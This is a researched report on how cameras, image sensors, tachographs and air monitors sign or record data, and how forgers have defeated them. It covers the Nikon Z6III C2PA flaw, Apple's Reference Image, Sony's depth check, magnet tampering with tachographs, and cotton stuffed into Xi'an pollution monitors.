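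The manifest is stored inside the file it protects. Because it is unfinished when the camera hashes the file, the camera leaves that section out of the hash and records where it begins and ends. The standard advises excluding only one section where possible, because attackers could insert data into any others.

Software that checks the picture repeats these calculations and then looks at the certificate. C2PA keeps a trust list of authorities that issue certificates to cameras and programs, and a separate list for timestamping services. Its conformance programme covers both (C2PA, 2025). A manifest is "valid" if the signature is correct and the certificate was in date and has not been revoked. It is "trusted" if the certificate also comes from an authority that the checker accepts. A forger can make his own certificate in a news agency's name and use it to produce a valid manifest, but not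 a trusted one.

### What a valid result asserts

A valid result shows an editor that the manifest belongs to this picture, that nobody has changed the picture since it was signed, and what the signer stated about it. As TV Technology points out, it does not prove that the statements are accurate, that nothing happened before the first signature, or that the signer is trustworthy.

The standard separates statements the signer makes from those it gathers from other sources. A caption typed in by the photographer belongs to the second group, so the camera's signature protects it from undetected alteration but is not evidence that it is accurate. Since version 2.0, the standard has focused on identifying the device or program that signed, and has left identifying the photographer to other specifications.

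C2PA's list of threats includes an attacker who feeds false data to the camera's processor and one who photographs a television screen. The standard also cannot stop anyone from deleting a manifest, so editors cannot treat a missing manifest as a sign of forgery.

### Keys taken from older cameras

Canon and Nikon both sold signing systems before C2PA existed, and both systems failed because someone extracted the signing keys. In November 2010 the Moscow software company ElcomSoft announced that it had extracted keys from Canon cameras. It used them to sign altered pictures, which Canon's verification kit accepted as originals. According to ElcomSoft's *Canon Original Data Security System Compromised* (2010), the Associated Press was using Canon's system to enforce its rules on photo manipulation. Computerworld reported ElcomSoft's view that Canon could not fix the design.

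ElcomSoft did the same to Nikon five months later. Katalov (2011), in *Nikon Image Authentication System*, explains that the camera hashed the image and its metadata separately and signed each hash with a 1,024-bit RSA key. The camera stored the private key in a way that let the researchers extract it, so they did not have to break the hash function or the signature scheme. Katalov, ElcomSoft's chief executive, named nine affected models and wrote that the leak invalidated the signatures of all current models, which suggests that they shared a key.

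These accounts come from a company that sells forensic software and benefits from the publicity, but it also published forged pictures that anyone with the manufacturers' checking software could test. Nikon had priced its system at $489, according to Nikon Rumors. Katalov says that Nikon replied only with a standard message advising him to contact his dealer, and that Canon had changed nothing in the six months since it heard of its own flaw.

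To recover, Nikon would have had to redesign how its cameras stored keys, create a new key, and update its checking software to reject the old one. In *Nikon Image Authentication System Cracked*, Schneier (2011) recalled co-writing a paper 15 years earlier that proposed a hash chain to limit the damage from a stolen key. C2PA relies on certificates, which an issuer can revoke without replacing the checking software.

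### The Z6III signs a picture it did not take

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released firmware for its Z6III, the first of its products to support C2PA signing. To sign photographs, an owner registers with Nikon Imaging Cloud, the company's online service, applies for a certificate, and loads it into the camera. The camera can record its model, the date and time, and the photographer's name, according to Nikon's *New Setup Menu Item*.

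Adam Horshack, a photographer, soon found a flaw in the Z6III's multiple-exposure mode, which can blend a new shot with an image file already on the memory card. The camera did not check where the file had come from, and it signed the result as its own photograph. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* describes his first demonstration. He photographed the words "Hacked by Horshack!" with one Z6III, without signing switched on, then used a second Z6III to blend that picture with a black frame and sign the result. An online checker run by the Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the standard, accepted the signed picture.

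Horshack later got the camera to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying a plane. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* notes that the signed image was an exact digital copy of the generated one, so he had not photographed a screen.

Unlike ElcomSoft, Horshack never needed the private key. The signatures were valid, but the camera's software had signed a stored file as if it were a new photograph. C2PA lets a program list the existing files it builds on as ingredients. Had the camera done so, a reader could have seen that the visible part came from an unsigned file. Horshack suggested the simpler fix of not signing multiple exposures at all.

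### Suspension, then revocation

Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service the next day. Its notice, which appears in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025), did not identify the problem. PetaPixel, in *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025), considered it almost certain that Nikon meant Horshack's discovery.

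The suspension stopped new users from getting certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing. The camera lost its certificate only when its owner next connected it to Nikon Imaging Cloud, so a forger had good reason not to connect it.

Later in September Nikon told registered users by email that it would invalidate every certificate issued between the launch and the suspension, and that the credentials on their pictures were "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance". A reporter who had photographed a demonstration on 30 August and signed the picture properly would have lost her proof too. The picture would still be genuine, but she would have to defend it by older means, such as her original files, other people's photographs or her own testimony.

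Nikon had little choice but to revoke the certificates, because a forged picture's signature looked the same as a genuine one's and the company had no obvious way to tell which owners had used the flaw. Horshack had said from the start that revocation would probably be necessary, and he told PetaPixel that Nikon had done everything it could.

The forged pictures still passed the usual checks after the revocation because the available tools did not, by default, look up whether a certificate had been revoked. When Horshack turned on that lookup, his pictures failed. He asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source checker, to make it the default. Nikon could not do this itself because it does not control the tools. The false certificates for 1.1.1.1 had gone unnoticed for a similar reason.

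Nikon promised to announce on its Imaging Cloud site when the service resumed. According to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, a full fix would probably need new firmware, for which Nikon had given no date. The service still appears to be suspended as of October 2026. A later update, version 2.01, changed remote shooting, autofocus and exposure, but What Digital Camera's *Nikon Z6 lll gets shooting boost as NX Tether gains new camera* lists no C2PA changes.

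### Why revocation needs timestamps

A thief can set a stolen camera's clock back to before the revocation, so only a trusted timestamp can distinguish the owner's earlier pictures from the thief's. Under the C2PA standard, a manifest stops being valid when its certificate expires or is revoked, unless it has a timestamp showing that the camera signed while the certificate was valid, in which case it can remain valid indefinitely. C2PA notes that timestamps also let an issuer revoke only some of a certificate's signatures, based on when they were made.

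Timestamps would not have kept the genuine Nikon pictures valid, however, because the firmware had the flaw from the first day and there was no earlier period when every signature could be trusted. They might even have kept forgeries valid, since a false picture stamped on 1 September would not have been affected by a revocation that took effect later in the month. To prevent this, Nikon would have had to date the revocation back to the launch.

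Cameras often lack timestamps because they work offline, as when a photographer in a war zone or a crowded stadium has no connection to a timestamping service. The standard therefore asks for a timestamp only where possible. Otherwise the camera can state a time from its own clock. Checkers may display that time but do not use it to judge the certificate. PetaPixel's *Photo Mechanic to Support C2PA, Giving Photographers Proof of Authorship* (2026) reports that Camera Bits, which makes the press photographers' program Photo Mechanic, has called timestamps "missing from most cameras that sign photos with C2PA".

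Somebody else can add the timestamp later. C2PA provides a type of manifest that proves the picture and its earlier manifest existed at a given time. On 11 May, Canon (2026) announced a newsroom system that adds timestamps from outside authorities after the camera has signed the picture. The system starts from the camera's manifest, issues certificates, and lets editors check the picture's history before publication. It works with the EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II, and Canon is introducing it first in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

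A timestamp that the newsroom adds at 17:30 is normally enough to show that the certificate was valid. But if people dispute whether a building was still standing at 14:00, when the photographer took the picture, the editor has only the camera's clock as evidence of the time, and Canon does not guarantee that the clock is right.

### From the newsroom to the reader

Editors crop pictures, adjust the colours and add captions, and after any change to the image, it no longer matches the camera's hash. A program that supports C2PA makes a new manifest with a hash of the edited picture and keeps the camera's manifest inside the file as the record of an ingredient. The reader's software checks the image against the newest hash, and the reader relies on the editing program's signed account of what happened between the two versions. An editor can remove an assertion from the earlier manifest, such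 as a location that would endanger a source, but the new claim has to declare the removal.

The chain breaks at the first program that does not support the standard. Photographers at many agencies sort and caption pictures in Photo Mechanic, and as of February 2026 its maker, Camera Bits, had still not released a public test version with C2PA. The company explained that Photoshop can easily sign a picture at the end because it keeps control of the picture while it is open, whereas Photo Mechanic has no single point through which every change passes.

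Files can lose more of their provenance data when they are published. A Sony spokesperson told TV Technology that it can disappear when someone exports, compresses or screen-records a file, or moves it to a system that doesn't support the standard. Adobe's video programs can attach credentials on export, but the company says it cannot guarantee that every website will support them. Thomas Bause Mason of the Society of Motion Picture and Television Engineers argues that television is further behind and that professional equipment cannot yet carry these records from end to end.

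One remedy is an invisible watermark that links to a stored copy of the manifest. Nikon and the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) announced in January 2024 that they were working on a watermark built into the camera. heise online warns of fragmentation, since Sony is working with the Associated Press, Canon with Reuters and Nikon with AFP. The risk is greater for watermarks than for signatures, for which all three manufacturers already use the C2PA format.

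### Prices and newsroom tests

The Z6III cost $2,697 in the United States in September 2025. Canon charges extra to activate C2PA on a camera but did not give the price in its announcement. Checking a picture can be free, since some of the tools are open source. However, a newsroom needs to build the check into its own systems so that journalists don't have to process every file by hand. Sony, which sells cameras that sign, also offers software to automate this.

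Canon says Reuters tested its two cameras before the launch and found that they reliably produced authenticated provenance data. Nikon Rumors noted that AFP had earlier reported a successful test of a prototype Nikon during the US elections. Both tests seem to have examined whether the system worked for honest photographers. Neither announcement mentions an attempt to make the camera sign something false. Horshack did this about a week after the Z6III's firmware came out.

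Newsrooms also have to decide how much weight to give a valid signature. Bruce MacCormack, who chairs the media provenance committee of the International Press Telecommunications Council, describes C2PA as an "express lane" for files from trusted parties. Unsigned files may need more checking by hand, but they are not suspicious in themselves. Sorting files this way could save time when most of them arrive unsigned, but a forgery with a valid signature would get less scrutiny than a genuine picture without one. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a short paper based on a longer technical study, advises against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

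## Signing inside the image sensor, from the ETH Zurich chip to Apple's Reference Image

Nikon's Z6III could sign a stored file as a new photograph because its software added the signature after the image had left the sensor. In most cameras that sign pictures, the sensor turns light into numbers and sends them over an internal connection to the main processor, which makes them into a picture and signs it. PetaPixel's *Researchers Come Up With Foolproof Method to Certify Real Photos* relays a warning from the magazine Fast Company that a hacker could intercept the data on this connection and substitute a synthetic image, which the camera would then sign. Such an attack would be hard. Apple (2026) adds that someone who takes over a device's operating system can alter the picture just before the device signs it.

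A sensor that signs its own data closes both gaps, because any later substitution invalidates the signature. Two such designs appeared in 2026, a research chip in March and a phone camera in September.

### The ETH Zurich chip

*In-sensor cryptographic signature generation* (Cardes, Bürgel and colleagues, 2026) describes a single chip that contains a sensor, a unit that continuously hashes pieces of the recording, and a unit that signs the hashes. The private key stays in the hardware, according to *As deepfakes rise, a chip could bring back trust* (2026), an announcement from IOB, the eye research institute in Basel that developed the chip with ETH Zurich. The system uploads the signed hashes to a public repository, such as a blockchain, while the recording can stay private.

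Anyone with the original recording can check it against the signed hash in the repository. The entry also shows that the recording existed by the time the repository received the hash. This limits the damage from a stolen key, since a thief could sign new data but could not backdate an entry.

The prototype records small voltages from beating heart cells, not images, and its makers used 180-nanometre technology, which the chip industry introduced around 1999. An image sensor would have far more data to hash. At 12 bits per pixel, a 12-megapixel picture is 18 megabytes, and video at 30 frames per second is 540 megabytes every second.

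Manufacturers can add C2PA signing to some existing cameras with a firmware update, but to adopt the ETH design, they would have to redesign their sensors and set up production of the new ones. PetaPixel quotes Fernando Cardes, who co-developed the chip, as saying the team is exploring how to reduce the cost.

Cardes also argues that a forger would have to attack the chip physically, which would make it practically impossible to mass-produce fakes for social media. That is reasonable for data substituted after the sensor, but a forger can also give an intact chip a false signal by applying an artificial voltage to the heart-cell sensor or holding a picture in front of a camera.

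Signing raw data also poses a practical problem because people can't view the data directly. Each pixel in a typical colour sensor measures only one colour, so software has to estimate the other two from neighbouring pixels, a step called demosaicing. The software also has to correct the uneven brightness caused by the lens. After these changes, the picture no longer matches the hash the sensor signed. A newspaper reader would therefore need the raw data as well, or would have to trust whoever converted it.

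### How Apple develops a signed negative

Apple's answer is to do the conversion on its own servers. Its Reference Image feature works with the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, which went on sale on 18 September 2026. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, explains the process in more detail than Apple's launch publicity. Sam Gregory is a longtime member of WITNESS, a human rights organization that helps people use video as evidence, and Apple briefed him before the launch. The process has six steps:

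1. In the factory, each sensor generates its own key pair. It never releases the private key, and Apple certifies the public one.
2. When the photographer selects Reference mode, the phone restarts the sensor in a state that prevents the sensor's firmware from changing any pixels.
3. The sensor signs the raw pixels together with a timestamp that sets the earliest possible time of capture.
4. The phone's security chip signs settings that the sensor cannot supply, such as focal length and digital zoom. The phone then obtains a second timestamp, which sets the latest possible time.
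5. The phone stores the result, which Apple calls a secure digital negative. If the photographer decides to develop it, the phone sends it to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for processing private data on its servers.
6. The servers check the signature and confirm that the sensor belongs to that phone. They convert the raw data into a viewable picture, and Apple's signing service signs it.

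The two timestamps give a range for the time of capture, whereas the press cameras often have only their own clocks. The phone requests a new timestamp every 15 minutes on average and keeps the latest. If it received one at 13:52, took the picture at 14:00 and received the second timestamp at 14:01, a viewer knows the time of capture to within nine minutes. A photographer with no connection between 9:00 and 18:00 would have a range of nine hours. Someone could widen the range by keeping the phone offline, but could not move it to another day.

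Apple can revoke a single photograph or every photograph from a particular sensor, according to its post, excerpted in *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026). Because each sensor has its own key, a thief who extracted one could imitate only that sensor. This is an improvement on Nikon's older system, in which one leaked key discredited every current model.

### What a viewer has to take on trust

A signature from the camera's main processor, a signature from the ETH chip and a reference image protect different parts of the journey from light to picture:

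| | Signature in the main processor | ETH Zurich chip | Apple Reference Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the device signs | the processed picture | hashes of the raw recording | the raw pixels |
| Would checks expose data substituted between sensor and processor? | no | yes | yes |
| Who makes the viewable picture | the camera's software, before signing | outside the design | Apple's servers |
| What the viewer checks | the certificate of the camera or editing program | the chip's signature and the public entry | Apple's signature |
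| Would the signature expose a photographed screen? | no | no | no |

A viewer of a reference image doesn't have to trust the phone's operating system or any editing program, but does have to trust Apple for almost everything else. Apple certifies the sensors, issues the timestamps, develops and signs the pictures, and can revoke them. Under C2PA, separate organizations can make the camera, issue its certificate and supply the timestamp.

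Apple's reply to this concern is that outsiders can inspect the software on its servers. Faq-mac's *Entender la nueva "Imagen de referencia" de Apple* (2026), a Spanish translation of Apple's post, explains that Apple enters every production version in an append-only log and publishes the program files. A phone sends data only to a server that can attest to running a version from the log. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* also offers rewards for finding faults. One researcher received $150,000 for a flaw he describes in Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026). The award suggests that outside inspection can work and that the servers' software has had serious faults.

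These checks help the photographer more than the viewer. The photographer's phone verifies the server before sending it a picture, but the viewer sees only the finished image and Apple's signature. The viewer has to assume that Apple's signing service signs only what the servers have checked. An employee who gained direct use of the signing key could put a valid signature on a picture that no sensor had taken.

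The negative would help settle a dispute about a developed picture, but after development the phone moves the negative to the deleted photos and erases it 30 days later unless the owner retrieves it. A photographer who expects someone to challenge her picture should therefore retrieve the negative within those 30 days.

### Anonymity that depends on the cloud

If a camera signs all its pictures with the same certificate, anyone can tell that they came from one camera. A photographer who publishes a portrait under her own name and later an anonymous picture of a police beating may reveal her identity. Apple instead puts the same company signature on every reference image, which is meant to prevent outside observers from telling whether any two images came from the same phone. Reference Image also omits location data, which Gregory regards as often inaccurate and a privacy risk.

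MacRumors' *iOS 27 Hints at 'Apple Reference Image' Photo Authentication* (2026) describes a privacy notice in a test version of the phone's software. According to the notice, authentication sends the raw image and the sensor's unique hardware identifiers to Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers. If Apple can revoke every picture from one sensor, something must connect those pictures to the sensor, even if outsiders cannot read it.

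InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers on the forums Hacker News and Reddit objected that the promise of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. Apple says its design prevents anyone, including Apple, from seeing the data during processing, and that it can revoke a fraudulent image without exposing the photographer. A witness whose safety depends on this anonymity has to judge whether Apple's software is inspected well enough.

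The protection covers only the developed picture. The negative carries the signature of one particular sensor, so a photographer who gives it to an editor to settle a dispute also provides evidence of which phone took the picture.

### A real photograph of a screen

A forger can get a signed picture of an event that never happened by generating the image with AI, displaying it on a good monitor in a dark room and photographing the monitor. This is called recapture, and it is the same trick as holding a photograph in front of an inspector's camera. The signature and timestamps are valid, but they show when the forger photographed the monitor.

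Signing inside the sensor offers no protection against someone photographing a screen. Apple defines "semantic authenticity" as faithfully showing what the sensor captured, and a photograph of a monitor meets that definition. It also fits Apple's description of a reference image as a real photograph taken by a real iPhone sensor at a specific time. The developers InfoQ cites raised the same objection and questioned whether the feature suits identity checks, where someone might photograph a passport on a screen instead of the passport itself.

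Recapture also weakens the argument that forgers could not work in bulk. A forger could put a phone on a stand in front of a monitor and have it photograph one generated picture after another, without opening the phone or extracting a key.

As a second defence, Apple uses an AI model to check whether the raw data has the physical characteristics of its sensors. If a series of pictures from one sensor deviates too far from those characteristics, Apple can revoke everything from that sensor. Apple keeps the model's workings secret, which Gregory considers defensible because publishing them would help attackers. The check seems best suited to detecting invented sensor data. A photograph of a monitor has the normal noise and defects of a real sensor, so the model would have to detect it by other signs, such as the faint stripes that appear when the screen's grid overlaps with the sensor's. Gregory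 notes that Apple's paper does not specify whether the model checks for recapture (photographs of existing images), although specialist camera apps have checked for it for some time.

Apple plans to add support for SynthID, Google's invisible watermark for AI-generated images, later in 2026. If the watermark survived being photographed from a monitor, it might expose some recaptured images. It would not catch pictures from programs that don't add the watermark, or an old photograph presented as new.

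### Sony's depth check

Sony's countermeasure records the distance to different parts of a scene, since a street has objects at many distances while a monitor is flat. Digital Camera World's *Thank you, Sony! Camera Verify combats fake photos with 3D image authentication* describes a beta version for still images, which creates depth data so that people can check that the camera photographed a physical, three-dimensional subject. The A7 IV supports the feature after a firmware update, so this method does not always require a new sensor.

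A camera with one lens can estimate depth by comparing the light that arrives through opposite sides of the lens, as many autofocus systems do. The two views coincide where the picture is in focus and shift apart elsewhere. The size of the shift depends on the blur. A point of light at distance z makes a spot of width

c = A f |z − s| / (z (s − f)),

where A is the width of the lens opening, f the focal length and s the distance at which the lens is focused.

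A 50 mm lens with a 25 mm opening, focused on a person 3 metres away, blurs each point on a chair 2 metres away into a spot about 0.21 mm wide, or roughly 40 pixels on a sensor with 0.005 mm pixels. A flat monitor facing the camera has almost the same blur everywhere, so the difference from a real scene is easy to measure. But if the lens is focused on a building 100 metres away, smoke at 200 metres makes spots of only 0.006 mm, about one pixel, so the blur in a real scene is nearly as uniform as on a monitor.

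If Sony's check works this way, it will be strongest for nearby subjects and weakest for distant ones, such as an explosion on the horizon. A forger could place a large lens in front of the monitor to make its picture appear far away, and claim that the scene was distant. For a nearby scene, the forger could print the people and the background separately and stand them at different distances from the camera, or hire actors to stage the scene so that its depth would be real.

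Someone could also attack the electronics. PetaPixel lists Sony among the companies whose cameras sign images in the main processor. Someone who can replace the image before it reaches the processor might also replace the data used to calculate depth. Signing both inside the sensor would prevent this.

Digital Camera World describes how the feature is meant to work but gives no evidence of how often it succeeds. A useful test would include distant scenes and flat subjects such as documents, and measure how many recaptured pictures pass and how many genuine ones fail. Even with a low error rate, most warnings could be false. Suppose a newsroom receives 10,000 pictures, of which 100 are recaptured, and the check classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It will flag 95 recaptured pictures and 495 genuine ones, so about five in six warnings will be false. An editor could use a warning as a reason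 to examine a picture more closely, but not to reject it.

### Who can take a reference image

Gregory has long wanted a feature like this. About fifteen years ago, after people had dismissed real footage from Syria and elsewhere as fake, WITNESS and the Guardian Project began building tools for trustworthy pictures, now called ProofMode. They discussed the idea with Apple in about 2016 or 2017. Gregory has also worked on C2PA's analysis of possible harms. He calls Apple's capture method the most reliable so far and praises it for not linking trust in a picture to the photographer's identity.

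Few witnesses can use Apple's Reference Image yet. Help Net Security's *Apple is building photo verification for the people who need it most* (2026) reports that the feature is unavailable in China at launch because of regulatory requirements, and that owners of the new phones in the EU cannot capture reference images. People with other recent Apple devices can develop and view the images but not take them. If editors come to expect a reference image, they may doubt genuine pictures from people with cheaper phones or in excluded countries.

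Apple has also built its system separately from C2PA, an effort that more than 500 companies have joined, according to 9to5Mac. A newsroom that receives both kinds of picture will have to check both kinds of signature. So far, Apple has promised only that other companies' viewers will be able to display its reference images beside the edited versions.

A reference image may also show more than a photographer wants to publish. If she blurs a protester's face in the ordinary photograph, the face remains visible in the reference image. Under C2PA, she could publish the blurred version with the editing program's signature. With Apple's system, she can publish the blurred picture without proof, or publish the reference image and expose the protester. She could also show the reference image privately to an editor, but readers would then have to trust the editor.

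## Digital tachographs and the manipulated motion sensor

Since at least 2009, truck drivers have fed false motion data to digital tachographs, which sign the data they record. The method is similar to photographing a screen with a camera that signs its pictures, but it can hide hours of driving instead of faking a single picture.

EU rules limit driving time and set minimum rest periods for drivers of trucks over 3.5 tonnes and of buses carrying more than nine people. A tachograph records who drove, when and how fast, so that police in any member country can check whether drivers follow these rules. But it sits in the cab, and both the driver and the haulier (the company that runs the truck) may want its records to be wrong. Older tachographs marked a waxed paper disc, but vehicles registered since 1 May 2006 must have digital ones.

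### From the gearbox to the signed record

The EU's tachograph regulation, in the version published by EUR-Lex (2024), divides the device into a motion sensor and a vehicle unit. The unit contains a processor, a clock, a memory, a printer and slots for two smart cards. A record takes shape in four steps:

1. The sensor, usually mounted on the gearbox, detects the turning of a shaft and sends pulses to the unit.
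2. The sensor encrypts this signal with keys that it shares with the unit, so a device spliced into the cable cannot simply invent pulses.
3. The unit works out speed and distance from the pulses. It stores the driver's activity in its own memory and on the driver's personal card.
4. When an inspector or the haulier downloads the data, the unit signs them.

Approved workshops install and calibrate the equipment and seal the sensor in place. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment on measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph* (2011) found these protections uneven. The EU had set no minimum standard for seals, some seals were fragile or easy to forge, and anyone could buy fakes online. The workshops came from the network that had serviced paper-disc tachographs. An estimated 30% of that network had been involved in fraud, though the authorities tried to exclude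 those workshops.

Driver cards were another weakness, and police organizations told the Commission that about 40% of tachograph fraud involved them. A driver could report his card lost and get a second one, or borrow a card from somebody who didn't need it. When his hours ran out, he could change cards and keep driving. The unit then signed an accurate record of the truck's movements under the wrong name.

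### A magnet beside the sensor

The other common fraud interferes with the measurement. A strong magnet beside the sensor stops it from registering the shaft's rotation. The truck may be doing 85 km/h, but the sensor sends an encrypted signal that the truck is stationary. The unit decrypts the signal, accepts it as genuine and records a rest period. An inspector who downloads the data will find that its signature is valid, even though the driver never took the break.

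Commercial Motor, a British trade magazine, reported in October 2009 that magistrates in Rochdale had fined a driver £200 for doing this. A later article in the magazine includes the remark that "nobody predicted that digital tachographs could be so easily corrupted by a simple magnet". Electronic devices came next, and some let the driver switch the false signal on and off from his seat. According to Autotypos' *Σε ποια περιοχή της Ελλάδας είχαμε 807 παραβάσεις από φορτηγά* (2026), Greek police warn that such devices also disable the speed limiter and the anti-lock brakes.

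Nobody had broken the encryption, so longer keys would not have helped. The Commission worried about the ageing ciphers and a possible key leak, but discussed both mainly as future risks. It estimated, again from informal police figures, that magnets and added devices already accounted for about 30% of tachograph offences.

The fraud can leave traces in the data. If a driver switches on a device at 85 km/h, the record may show the truck stopping within a second, whereas emergency braking would take about four seconds. Libertatea's *Șofer de TIR din Bacău prins cu „telecomanda* (2026) reports that in February 2026 police in Bacău, Romania, downloaded data from a driver's card and tachograph, saw signs of manipulation, and only then searched the cab and found a remote control. Police can detect the fraud this way only if the data are detailed enough and the driver is careless about when he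 uses the device.

### How often inspectors find manipulation

Estimates of how many vehicles have manipulated tachographs range from about one in 640 to almost one in three, depending mainly on how inspectors choose the vehicles. ROADPOL's *Manipulating Tachographs On the Rise* (2021), a notice from the European network of traffic police, reports 796 manipulated tachographs among 329,429 trucks and buses checked in one week of February 2021, or 0.24%. The rate the previous October was 0.16%, but that figure covers only trucks. In targeted checks of foreign trucks in early 2010, British police found tampering in 30%.

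The Dutch transport inspectorate, ILT, finds manipulation in 5 to 30% of its inspections, according to Trans.info's *Authorities in Netherlands calculate annual losses caused by tachograph manipulation*. One inspector says the rate rises when his colleagues discover the latest method and falls when cheats invent another. A low rate may therefore mean that fewer people are cheating or that inspectors don't yet know what to look for.

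ILT says a manipulation costs about €3,000 and earns hauliers much more than that. They also run little risk of a check. EU countries stopped 3.56 million vehicles in 2021 and 2022, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024). If the fleet is still about six million vehicles, as it was in 2010, a truck is checked at the roadside about once every three and a half years on average. Inspectors also examine records at hauliers' offices, where they find more offences per working day checked.

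ILT estimates the social damage in the Netherlands at €700 million to €800 million a year. The Commission's 2011 assessment put the cost of all accidents caused by tired professional drivers across the EU at €2.8 billion. The Dutch figure must therefore include large costs other than accidents, such as unfair competition, or rest on very different assumptions.

### A second source of motion data

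The EU first responded to the magnets with a 2009 amendment, published by EUR-Lex, which called for better protection of the sensor and for additional, independent sources of movement data. The Commission suggested taking this data from satellite or mobile-phone positioning, or from other moving parts of the vehicle. It expected the changes to make manipulation more complicated but not impossible.

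The smart tachograph adds a satellite receiver, which a magnet on the gearbox does not affect. If the motion sensor indicates that a truck has been parked for three hours, but the satellite positions at the start and end of that period are 240 km apart, either the motion sensor data or the satellite data is wrong.

A cheat could instead imitate the satellites with a small transmitter. Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, authenticates its navigation messages so that receivers can detect forged ones. This protects the data entering the tachograph, as the unit's own signature protects its output. The protection has gaps because most receivers combine Galileo with other systems, and some of those signals are not authenticated. *On the Limits of Cross-Authentication Checks for GNSS Signals* (Ardizzon, Crosara and colleagues, 2023) analyses attacks on receivers that compare authenticated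 with unauthenticated signals. It shows that how freely an attacker can shift the calculated position depends on which checks the receiver makes and how many open signals the attacker can alter. The paper covers satellite receivers in general, so it does not establish how easily someone could fool a tachograph.

The smart tachograph also has a short-range radio that sends data to inspectors while the truck is moving. Bulgaria's road transport agency has seven antennas to receive this data. Darik News' *Контрол на пътя* (2026) reports that on two days in February and March 2026, the agency's inspectors examined 108 trucks and buses and found 27 violations, 15 of them involving tachographs or working hours. The agency says the antennas make checks much more effective, but it gives no comparison with random stops. The listed offences include driving without a card or with someone else's, but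 none involves magnets or electronic devices. The antenna can also provide an outside measurement of speed. If a truck passes it at 85 km/h while transmitting a speed of zero, inspectors have good reason to stop it.

### Refitting the fleet

The EU has introduced the new devices in stages:

- From 15 June 2019, new vehicles had to have a smart tachograph, according to the European Parliament's *Road transport* (2018).
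- By 19 August 2025, vehicles over 3.5 tonnes in international transport had to have the second version (TachoSafe's *Post-G2V2* (2025)).
- From 24 December 2025, newly registered vehicles needed the final form of that version, which checks Galileo's authentication (Eurowag's *Tachograph Forum organized by European Commission, DG MOVE* (2026)).
- On 1 July 2026, the rules on rest periods and tachographs took effect for vans over 2.5 tonnes that cross borders or carry goods within a foreign country, as the European Labour Authority's *Driving and rest rules and compulsory tachographs apply to light commercial vehicles* explains.

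Refitting matters because trucks last a long time. The EU and its close neighbours registered about 400,000 new commercial vehicles a year around 2010, so replacing a fleet of six million would take 15 years. In 2021 and 2022, 12% of the vehicles that inspectors stopped still had a tachograph with paper discs. The refitting deadlines don't apply to trucks that never leave their own country, so those trucks can keep older devices for longer.

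The cost of refitting includes the unit, the workshop's labour and the time the vehicle is off the road. At an assumed €1,000 per vehicle, refitting a million vehicles would cost €1 billion. Workshop capacity is also limited. Ireland's Road Safety Authority warned van owners in *Smart tachograph 2 (LCVs)* that waits could be long if too many of them booked late. The manufacturer AUMOVIO gave the same warning and noted that fines could reach €1,500 in Germany and €3,328 in Italy. Most of the burden falls on small firms, since at least 80% of hauliers in almost every EU country had fewer than ten employees in 2009.

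### Has manipulation fallen?

The EU's figures do not show a clear decline. The table draws on the European Commission's 2024 report and the previous one, *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2023). The last column is the total number of offences multiplied by the share that concerned recording equipment.

| Years | Vehicles stopped at the roadside | All offences | Share involving recording equipment | Approximate number |
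|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | 4.98 million | 3.41 million | 12% | 409,000 |
| 2019–20 | 4.11 million | 2.25 million | 9% | 203,000 |
| 2021–22 | 3.56 million | 3.03 million | 12% | 364,000 |

The totals include offences found at company offices, and the equipment category covers faulty tachographs as well as manipulated ones. The first row also includes the United Kingdom, and the pandemic disrupted the checks counted in the second. In roadside checks alone, misuse and manipulation rose from 4% of offences in 2019–20 to 6% in 2021–22.

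These figures are also too early to judge the smart tachograph, which inspectors recorded in only about 2% of the vehicles they stopped in 2021 and 2022. Denmark and Spain recorded none, probably because they counted them as ordinary digital tachographs. Later figures may also be hard to interpret, because inspectors have less equipment for detecting fraud. The number of devices they had for reading tachographs fell from 13,031 to 8,336 between the last two periods.

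Police still find manipulation. In the same week as the Bacău case, Romanian officers found a magnet on another truck. In November 2026 Austrian police stopped a driver they suspected of manipulating his records and counted 34 violations, according to Transport Online's *Poolse vrachtwagenchauffeur betrapt op manipulatie tachograaf* (2026). The Romanian report does not give the tachographs' generation, so these cases do not show whether the new devices resist manipulation better.

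### Cotton in the air monitors of Xi'an

Officials in the Chinese city of Xi'an used cotton to lower the readings at a government air monitoring station. The station, in the Chang'an district, was one of more than 1,300 that the environment ministry controlled directly, and it sent readings to Beijing every hour. District staff were not allowed to enter, but they secretly copied the key when the station moved to a new roof in February 2016. They then stuffed the sampler inlets with cotton, which filtered out some of the dust before the instruments measured it. The district's environment chief had told them to bring the readings down.

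Staff tampered with air pollution monitors in Xi'an 28 times in February and early March, according to court papers described in Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi’an Air Pollution Readings* (2018). Caixin's *Seven Imprisoned for Stuffing Cotton Into Air Pollution Monitors to Skew Readings* (2017) reports that they had obtained computer passwords and used them to alter data. Signing the readings at the instrument could have exposed the altered data, but it would not have detected or prevented the use of cotton stuffed into the monitors.

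The national monitoring centre noticed unusually low figures during an audit on 5 March. According to the court case summary on InforMEA, a UN portal for environmental law, the Chang'an station's reading for PM10, or coarse dust, fell from 361 to 213 in three hours that evening, while the average at nearby stations rose from 316 to 361. If Chang'an's reading had risen at the same rate, it would have reached about 412, almost twice the reported figure. The next afternoon, while nearby readings hardly changed, Chang'an's jumped from 188 to 426 in an hour, perhaps because someone had removed the cotton. In a second case, in Yanliang district, one station reported about 15 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre while others nearby reported more than four times as much.

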